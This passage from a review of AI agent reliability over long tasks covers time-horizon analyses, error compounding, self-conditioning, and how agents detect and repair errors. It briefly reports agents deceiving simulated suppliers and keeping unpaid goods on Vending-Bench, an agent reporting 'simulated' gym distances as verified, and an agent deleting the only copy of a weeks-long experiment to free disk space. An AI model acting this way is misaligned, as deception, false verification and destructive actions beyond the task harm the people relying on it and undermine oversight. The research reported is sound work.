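| Human times contain errors | 6% to 11% too large, or unchanged, depending on the kind of error |
| The analyst drops tasks that every model or no model solves | 1 becomes 1.69 |

Correlated runs are the most worrying of these, because they can make the hazard falsely appear to rise. If a server fault ruins several runs that METR launched together, they fail together for a reason unrelated to the task. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference, but his test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. Using only pairs from different batches excludes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of faults that affect every batch. The correlation would have to be large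 to overturn the result for the leading models, at least 0.57 in the first release and 0.26 in the second.

A change in the mix of tasks could also create the effect, and this possibility is more concerning. People completed few of METR's longest tasks under timed conditions, so longer tasks are more likely to have estimated times. In a note for METR, Alex Barry found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, a wider error than for individual timings. Random error in the times would normally make the shift too large, and correcting for it with Barry's figures lowers the median 1/k of the leading models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the second release. But this correction goes too far if the true times scatter around the recorded ones rather than the reverse, and the data don't show which kind of error METR's estimates contain.

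A curve with β below 1 can't rule out a rising hazard. This mathematical result is much firmer than the reanalysis because it follows in a few lines from decades-old theorems. The reanalysis has one author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding and that he checked the results himself. Researchers could test the reanalysis's main assumption by cutting one task off at several points and running an agent many times on each version.

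### Typical tasks and average tasks

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also complicates the 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated the size of these differences with item-response theory, a method examiners use to rate students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Each AI gets an ability and each task gets a difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a random component specific to that task. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than is usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

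An 80% horizon can therefore refer to a task of typical difficulty or to a task picked at random. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on typical one-hour tasks, and whose odds of success fall with the 1.5th power of task length, succeeds on 80% of attempts at a typical 24-minute task. Its success rate is 28% on a 24-minute task that is one standard deviation harder, and 98% on one that is one standard deviation easier. The average of the three rates is 69%, because the added difficulty lowers the rate by 52 percentage points while the reduced difficulty raises it by only 18. At a 50% success rate, the two changes are equal in size, so both definitions give the same horizon.

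Moss estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks and 21 minutes for typical tasks. METR's figure of 15 minutes lies between the two. Moss first described METR's method as measuring performance on typical tasks. A METR researcher replied that it comes closer to the random-task definition, since METR fits its curve to every task of a given length without identifying which ones are typical. Moss agreed that his description was wrong but still didn't think METR's curve captured the average properly.

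Moss's gap between the two horizons is probably too wide, because he treated METR's human times as exact. A task that METR listed at one hour but that really takes four therefore looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. He expects modelling errors in the times to bring the horizons closer together. The choice of definition matters less for forecasts than for describing current models. If horizons keep growing exponentially, Moss expects an AI to complete typical one-month tasks 80% of the time by February 2029, and randomly chosen ones by October 2030.

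Fithian and Nguyen also fitted an item-response model. They let the spread of difficulty change with task length and averaged over that spread to get each AI's success curve. Repeated runs by the same AI on the same task were more alike than chance would predict, even after accounting for the task's difficulty. A single difficulty score therefore omits some of what affects success, such as whether a task suits one AI better than another.

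Plotting each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, gave a result almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. The ability estimate draws on every task an AI attempts, so it is little affected by the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. METR's figures may be a better guide to which AI is more able, and by how much, than to the length of task each can complete.

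### How quickly a single task becomes feasible

A suite's average success rate can rise slowly even when the success rate on each task jumps from near 0% to near 100%, if the jumps happen at different times.

One example is the mixture that produces METR's formula with β = 1. The agent starts with a one-hour horizon and attempts eight-hour tasks, each with a constant hazard. The table shows three of these tasks as the horizon doubles, assuming that each doubling halves every task's hazard. One task is easier than 90% of the others, one is in the middle, and one is harder than 90%.

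| Doublings of the horizon | Easy task | Middle task | Hard task | Average of all eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0.4% | below 0.01% | 11% |
| 1 | 66% | 6% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 1% | 33% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 71% | 32% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 80% |
| 6 | 99% | 92% | 75% | 89% |

The hard task goes from 10% to 75% in three doublings, or about 13 months at the current rate. The average takes 4.75 doublings, or about 20 months, to rise by the same amount.

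If the hazard rises within tasks, the change is faster still. With k at 2, which is close to Zhao's median for leading models in the second release, the change would take one and a half doublings, or about six months. This estimate assumes that progress has the same effect on a task as shortening it would, which is also a guess, but it doesn't assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued.

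Progress on individual tasks can be more sudden than any of these curves. Barry's note for METR lists the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't pass every time. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 100% on one of them, training a small chat model, and from 25% to 100% on another, but stayed at 0% on a third. Between the two models, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12. On a log-logistic curve with METR's shared slope (β of about 0.84), that would raise success on an average eight-hour task only from about 40% to 58%. The six tasks are not a fair sample, because Barry chose ones where Opus 4.5 had room to improve, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem that most of them pose. Leaving out all the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7.

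It is harder to predict when a particular task will become feasible than how fast the change will be. Both tasks in the table take a person eight hours, but the hard one reaches 75% about four and a half doublings after the easy one, which is 19 months at the current rate. Someone worried about a specific ability would learn more from running an agent repeatedly on a task that requires it than from the agent's time horizon.

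## Do earlier errors cause later ones? Experiments that follow agents step by step

A success curve shows only whether whole tasks succeed. Researchers who score every step of a run can see whether errors become more common as the run goes on, and whether earlier errors cause later ones.

An early error can lead to later ones in two ways. Suppose a bookkeeper copies the wrong balance onto a new page. Every balance after that will be wrong, even if she adds correctly, because each is calculated from the one before. The first mistake might also make her more likely to make new ones. Correcting the first balance would fix the errors carried forward from it, but not the new mistakes.

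### A running total with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests for new mistakes with an addition exercise. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers after those two words are 88 and 57. The exercise gives the model both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so a wrong answer is a failure of execution, the paper's term for carrying out a plan that is already known.

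The researchers score the answers in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly at a given turn, even if the previous total was wrong. By this measure, a model that writes 58 instead of 57 and then adds 10 to get 68 has made only one error. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no error so far. Since turn accuracy ignores inherited errors, it falls only when the model makes new errors more often.

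They tested Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion) on 100 runs each, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so first-turn accuracy was a very poor guide to how many turns a model would complete without an error.

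Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when smaller ones were almost as accurate on the first turn. Extra knowledge can't explain this, because the exercise requires none. The paper suggests that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits that average out errors. But when the researchers imitated this by taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn, the gain was small. Voting removes errors that differ between answers, so many of the errors were probably shared by the answers.

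The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part therefore seems to be keeping a total up to date while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also suggests this. It gave models from the same Qwen3 family a counter to write down and read back at every step, then inserted blocks of extra text into the context. The extra text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work within each step.

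### Planting errors in the history

A model's accuracy on each turn might fall because the conversation record gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. Both happen together in an ordinary run. To separate them, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The record is equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy between versions must come from the errors.

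Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, so length alone has some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The paper uses "self-conditioning" to mean a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. The proposed explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals is another wrong total. This tendency to continue a pattern is useful when a prompt opens with correct worked examples.

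Increasing model size helped with length but not with planted errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers planted more errors in it.

Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and it did best when it saw the fewest. This fits self-conditioning, but hiding turns also shortens the context, so this result alone doesn't separate the two causes. Hiding the history also suits this exercise unusually well because the next total depends only on the last one, whereas an agent repairing a program needs to remember some of its earlier work.

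Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, were the exception. With Qwen3's reasoning mode switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have trained these models to produce right answers instead of likely continuations, or the cause may be that the software deletes the working after each turn, so the model works through each new turn afresh. Writing out the steps was not enough by itself, because Gemma3 models that did so without this training were still affected by planted errors. That result is less certain, since the researchers had to invent the earlier working, which may not have resembled what the models would have written.

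Self-conditioning can't explain why task accuracy falls so quickly, however. Task accuracy counts only runs with no error so far, so it depends entirely on how accurate the model is when its history contains no errors of its own. Qwen3-32B's failure within 15 turns must therefore come from its ordinary error rate and any harm from the growing record. After the first error, self-conditioning makes a run likely to go badly wrong, which matters on tasks where one mistake could have been tolerated or repaired.

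### How many steps fit in one turn

The same study measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Even the largest models managed no more than six without writing out their steps, while reasoning models did far better.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Error rate per step if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
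| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies pⁿ and assumes that the model never corrects itself. A model that checks its sums while it reasons could make many more errors than the column implies and catch most of them. The counts are also rough, because the researchers ran these models only 20 to 50 times each. They add that a model could in principle learn to sum a list in parallel, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean it carried out the steps one after another. GPT-5's 2,176 steps in one turn therefore don't show that it could take 2,176 separate turns without an error.

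Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, write code for three-dimensional scenes in which events unfold in stages. On one group of tasks, Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages. When it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, its score fell more gradually, as Astra's did. At 13 stages, both scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. Astra's score fell least when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. The benchmark doesn't plant errors, and a scene with more stages may simply be harder to get right, so these results don't show whether early errors caused later ones.

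### Inherited errors in longer work

Outside controlled exercises, it is harder to tell what caused an error. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the researchers read failed runs that another team had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found something resembling self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of success. The researchers warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, which would happen even if its history contained no errors.

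Inherited errors are easier to recognise. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has agents analyse data over many turns and sorts their mistakes into types, three of which are specific to long work. The most common of these is the cascade error, in which a turn is correct in itself but builds on an earlier wrong result. Such a turn would count as correct under the turn accuracy measure in the running-total exercise. In the other two types, the agent forgets relevant information or uses the wrong version of its own analysis. Together, the three types made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of failures. Cascades were more common than forgetting, which suggests that the agents could usually find their earlier work but did not always notice that it was wrong.

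*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives a similar example from database work. An agent builds an intermediate table but leaves out the filter for deleted records, and every later figure based on that table comes out too high. The paper collects over 3,100 runs from four kinds of work (web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robotics). A language model labelled the causes of the failed runs and attributed much of the failure to poor planning, lost constraints and memory limits, so inherited errors are only part of the cause. On 40 runs, the model's labels agreed closely with one person's (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two people labelling runs independently agreed less well, at 0.61, so the categories leave room for interpretation.

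The same paper plots success against the number of sub-tasks for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success generally held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few sub-tasks for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. Robotics tasks got much harder when they were extended even slightly.

If the failure rate were constant, the largest drop in success would come first. An agent that completes each sub-task 80% of the time, for example, would go from 80% success to 64%, 51% and 41% as sub-tasks are added. A gentle decline followed by a steep one instead means that each additional sub-task carries more risk than the one before. Early errors that cause later ones could produce this pattern, but only if the early errors didn't make the whole task fail by themselves. Harder sub-tasks, the effort of coordinating sub-tasks, or a context that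 fills up would also produce it, and HORIZON doesn't vary these separately.

### A claim that success falls faster than independent steps predict

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) make the strongest claim against independence in *Beyond pass@1*. They conclude that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if every step failed independently, and that an agent that makes one error tends to persist in it. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by how long the tasks take people. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

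The paper's baseline treats tasks in the second group as twice as long as short ones, and tasks in the third group as four times as long. A model that completes short tasks with probability p should then complete tasks in those groups with probability p² and p⁴. The table below applies this to all ten models and averages the results. For the last group, which the paper doesn't use in this comparison, the table doubles the exponent again to p⁸.

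| Time the task takes people | Average success observed | Average predicted by independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | starting point |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 46% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 29% |

Success falls slightly faster than the baseline at first, then more slowly, and then stops falling. The paper supports its claim with two examples. Qwen3 30B completed 22% of tasks in the third group instead of the predicted 33%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12% in the second group instead of 29%. But eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, beat the baseline in the third group. A baseline based on human time would be even lower, because people take at least six times as long on tasks in the third group as on the short ones.

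The flattening doesn't show that errors are independent either. Human time is a poor measure of how much work these agents had to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of that length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores that include partial credit fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for programming. Each group also mixes easy and hard tasks, and as Zhao showed for METR's data, such a mix flattens the average regardless of what happens within a run.

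Khanal and colleagues found that the share of runs that ended before the agent finished even the first sub-task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They take this as evidence that errors lead to further errors, but it could equally mean that long tasks are harder to start.

The study also tries to detect meltdowns, in which an agent stops working coherently. It flags a run if any five consecutive tool calls use at least four different tools. This rule flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and none of the runs by several weaker models. However, the rule misses an agent that is stuck repeating the same call, because that agent uses only one tool. Such loops are the clearest example of one error leading to another. The harness also stopped any run that made an identical call three times within six steps, so the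 study can't show how often an agent would have escaped the loop.

### What clustering does to the odds

The paper argues on theoretical grounds that if errors are correlated, long tasks fail exponentially more often than they would if errors were independent. But at the same average accuracy, correlation makes error-free runs more likely.

Suppose two agents each get 99% of steps right on average. The first agent's errors are independent, while the second's cluster in certain runs. In nine out of ten runs, the second agent gets 99.9% of steps right. In the remaining one in ten, it gets only 90.9% right from the start, perhaps because it misread the instructions.

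| Outcome | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| No error in 10 steps | 90% | 93% |
| No error in 100 steps | 37% | 81% |
| No error in 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 33% |
| At most three errors in 100 steps | 98% | 90% |

Both agents make one error per 100 steps on average. The second agent makes most of its errors in runs that have already failed, so its other runs have fewer errors. This helps more on longer tasks. The benefit holds for any mix of good and bad runs, because the average of several numbers' nth powers is never lower than the nth power of their average.

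Self-conditioning has the same effect. For example, an agent might be 99.9% accurate until its first error and 90% accurate afterwards. Over 100 steps it averages about 99.4%, so pⁿ predicts that 56% of runs will contain no error. The true figure is 90%, because the drop in accuracy affects only runs that already contain an error.

As the last row of the table shows, clustering hurts when a task tolerates up to three errors or the agent can repair that many. Scattered errors are then nearly harmless, but the second agent makes about nine errors in each of its bad runs, so it fails nearly all of them. The ability to repair occasional errors therefore helps an agent less if its errors come in bursts.

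The formula pⁿ can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how p is measured. If p is the average over whole runs and errors cluster, the formula predicts too few error-free runs. If p comes from the first few steps and accuracy declines as the record grows, as it did for Qwen3 and Gemma3, the formula predicts too many. Independence is still a useful baseline for comparison, but a gap between the prediction and the results can have several causes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

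### A simulated year in business

In some long tasks, an agent can make many errors and still keep going. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, restocks the machine, and deals with late deliveries and refund claims. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The score is the bank balance at the end. A run ends early only if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

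A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Even if only one message in a thousand contained a mistake, just 5% of 3,000-message runs would have none, so nearly every run must include several. A single bad order costs some money but doesn't end the business. Clustered errors would do the most damage on this kind of task, because a model that made one bad decision after another could lose everything.

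The best current models don't seem to do this. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a stated margin of $1,074. If that margin is a standard error or something wider, none of the five runs can have ended at zero, because a single zero would have made the standard error at least a quarter of the average, or about $3,900. The same is true of the other models in the top ten, whose margins are all below a fifth of their averages. Andon Labs also reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

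This evidence covers only the best models. A model whose runs often collapsed would have a low average, so it would be unlikely to reach the top ten, and another 53 models rank below those. The average also depends on more than avoiding errors, because good prices, whether obtained honestly or by deception, can make up for many small mistakes over a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives three newer models' results as $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Opus 5. All three deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

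## How agents detect and repair errors

An agent that runs a simulated business for a year can survive many mistakes because most do little harm. But an agent has to repair any mistake that would otherwise ruin its task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for a flight. At step three it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step four it types the airport code there. It recognises the problem at step five and reopens the airline's site at step eight to resume the search.

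Repairing an error can involve four stages: evidence of the error appears, and the agent notices it, finds the cause and undoes the damage. A failure at any stage can leave the error in place. If the stages were independent and an agent got through each one 80% of the time, it would complete about 41% of its repairs.

Agents sometimes repair errors without showing that they recognised them. Duan and colleagues recorded 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of web and desktop tasks, and agents repaired 725 of them, or 52%. In 172 of those repairs, the annotators could find no point where the agent recognised the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages when it already has all the information it needs, and then pick the right product.

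*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. Across 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and bioinformatics, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The two results are compatible because Duan and colleagues count each error that an agent repairs, even if the task later fails, while Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the whole task succeeds. An agent that makes two serious errors and repairs each of them half the time would repair both in only a quarter of its runs.

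Recovery also varies between models. Duan and colleagues compared three models on largely the same desktop tasks and found that they repaired 46%, 61% and 66% of their errors. The model with the lowest repair rate also made the most errors, nearly two per run, while the other two made about one or fewer. But a model that avoids errors is not always good at repairing them. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a growing program step by step, with one chance to fix the code whenever a test failed. The number of steps a model completed was only partly correlated with how often it recovered. GPT-5 did best on both measures, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing a moderate number of steps.

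### Evidence of the error

Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents mostly failed to notice their own mistakes but still recovered. Agents doing other work in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. The choice of harness made little difference. The researchers attribute the software-engineering agents' recovery to the error messages and failed tests that broken code often produces. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of work differ in more than their feedback.

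*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) put 14 agents, each using a different model, into a shared survival game for seven hours. When the game signalled a problem, the agents usually overcame it. Every agent that starved found food and recovered, and every builder that chose an invalid site eventually found a valid one. This could take many attempts. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had its building sites rejected 468 times before it succeeded. Recovering this way would be a poor approach if each attempt cost money.

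The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five of them built all 37 pieces of a house while a counter showed their progress. The game's guide also describes a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. Three of the five fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities once the counter reached 37. Similarly, 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and many then got no further than the first floors of the dungeon.

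These results come from a single run. The agents also chose their own goals after an introductory course, so they may have left a door unlocked on purpose. The difference between prompted and unprompted problems still fits what Rahman and colleagues found. It also suggests that tests with clear error messages overstate how well agents will recover on work without them.

Agents don't always repair the failures they can see. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines how agents behave when hardware faults corrupt their output. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs in which a fault had garbled a tool call. Some saw that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's required format and found the mismatch. But agents never recovered when the corrupted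 output contained no valid action, because the test software then ended the run. Recovery therefore depends partly on whether the software running the agent gives it another turn.

### Noticing the error

Repeating an action that has just failed is a sign that an agent isn't using the evidence. In 2025, METR read 31 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4 and 32 by one built on o1, an early reasoning model, and classified each run by its main kind of failure.

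| Kind of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated actions caused more than a third of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, sometimes without checking the answer. An agent that doesn't check may never see evidence of its mistake. The two models' failures are not directly comparable, because o1 completed more tasks and so failed on harder ones.

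*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Agents usually had evidence of the fault. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. One agent responsible for checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Better error messages would not have helped much there, because the agent had already read the warning. The paper suggests giving the evidence to an independent judge and estimates, from reading the records, that this could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs. Nobody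 reran the tasks with a judge to test that estimate.

Rahman and colleagues also include successful runs, and found that agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of cases. Agents noticed it in the other 61.5%, but solved the task in only 30.5% of all cases. Even if the agent noticed the mistake in every run that recovered, noticing led to success at most half the time. When agents noticed the mistake but still failed, the cause must have been a later stage of repair or further mistakes.

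### Finding the cause

Agents often notice a problem long after it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in failed runs, the median distance between the fault and the failing output was about two thirds of the run. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes but mostly resulted from earlier errors, especially in reasoning and planning. If an agent looks for a file in the wrong folder because it misunderstood the project, correcting the folder name fixes that command, but the agent still misunderstands the project.

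Researchers test this stage by giving a model the full record of a run and asking where the run went wrong. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The best of 20 models agreed with the labels on 81.6% of steps, but it agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suspect that an early mistake causes so many later ones that the original is hard to pick out. The models also tended to call wrong steps correct, which is a problem for an agent that has to check its own work.

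Results are worse on longer runs. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The best scores were 27% in software engineering and 32% in terminal work. Most of Fan and colleagues' runs had fewer than 16 steps, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. The judges in both studies could read the whole run, including how it ended, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to find a mistake before its later consequences are visible.

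Training can teach a model to locate the first mistake in a run, and size alone does not seem to be enough. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. It also worked on bioinformatics runs, although it was trained only on coding and terminal work.

### Undoing the damage

An agent that has found the cause of an error must also remove the error's effects, including any false belief left in its notes or plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents responded to the fault in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they repeated the same loop with slight variations.

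The study records no complete repairs, partly because of how it selected its cases. It includes only failed runs, and for each run it records the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. A fault that agents fully repaired would not qualify, so the study can't give a recovery rate. Agents did make such repairs in some runs. Human labellers had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these the study placed the fault later than they had. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the marked mistake and failed because of a different one.

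An AI model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and the paper reports no check by human annotators using the same protocol. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. The two labels need not match exactly, because the human label marks the decisive mistake, which can come after the fault that led to it. Even so, the figures for unused evidence depend on one model's annotations.

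Returning an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to repair an error. By the study's assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

Restoring only part of the state can also create new errors. If the harness restores the files but not the agent's context, the agent may treat work as finished when the restore has erased it. If the harness restores only the context, the agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the files and the context, and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt when it returns to an earlier state. The paper reports that this raised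 success rates and partial progress across several models and harnesses.

A checkpoint can restore only what it saved. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent completed the build, and the test scored the run as solved. To prevent this kind of error, an agent has to check before it acts, because noticing the error afterwards doesn't bring the data back.

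### Training agents to recover

Early attempts at self-correction consisted of asking a model to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that this did not reliably improve answers to reasoning questions, and that models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and those answers are not available in ordinary use.

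In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained models to do better on a second attempt. Showing a model examples of good corrections had not worked well, partly because the mistakes in the examples differed from the model's own. Ross and colleagues had solved the same problem in imitation learning with DAgger, which trains the learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Kumar and colleagues likewise had the model correct its own answers during training, and rewarded it for turning a wrong answer into a right one. They also had to keep the model from learning to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

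Agents can learn from longer records that include failed commands and the repairs that followed. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,000 runs by a stronger model. They cut the training records at four lengths and tested each resulting agent eight times on every task. They counted a success as a recovery if the agent had run into a particular failure and diagnosed it.

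| Length of training records | Successful attempts | Successes that avoided the failure | Successes that recovered from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 17 | 61 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 27 | 83 |

Agents trained on short records tended to stop too early. Extending the records from 4,000 tokens to 12,000 raised the number of successful recoveries by a third. Extending them further to 16,000 tokens added almost no successful recoveries and raised their average length from 12.6 rounds of interaction to 15.1. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working when it no longer needs to.

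The table provides only limited evidence about recovery. Successes that avoided the failure grew faster than recoveries, so the share of successes that involved a recovery fell from 78% to 74% between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens. The longer records may have made the agent better at the tasks in general, rather than at recovery in particular. Calculating a recovery rate would also require counting the attempts in which the agent met the failure and did not overcome it.

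Choosing which records to use helped more than lengthening all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on records cut at 8,000 tokens, then continued with 16,000-token records, keeping only the three quarters to whose later parts the model already assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. The model assigns higher probability to continuations that resemble what it might have done itself, so this result agrees with the older finding that a learner benefits most from situations it could get into.

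### Voting before each step

An agent can also stop errors from taking effect by doing each piece of work several times and comparing the results. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this for computers in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Suppose three copies of a part do the same calculation, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

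The parts that count the votes can fail too. Von Neumann therefore repeated the copying and voting throughout the calculation to remove errors before they built up. He showed that a machine built this way can be far more reliable than one without the extra copies, if its parts fail rarely enough and don't tend to fail together.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to language models. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

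Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Without the rest of the history, the model had no long record of earlier errors to imitate, so self-conditioning could not build up.

For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and it is less likely by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k. This is true of every such sequence, so the odds that the right answer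 wins are (p / (1 − p))^k to 1. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

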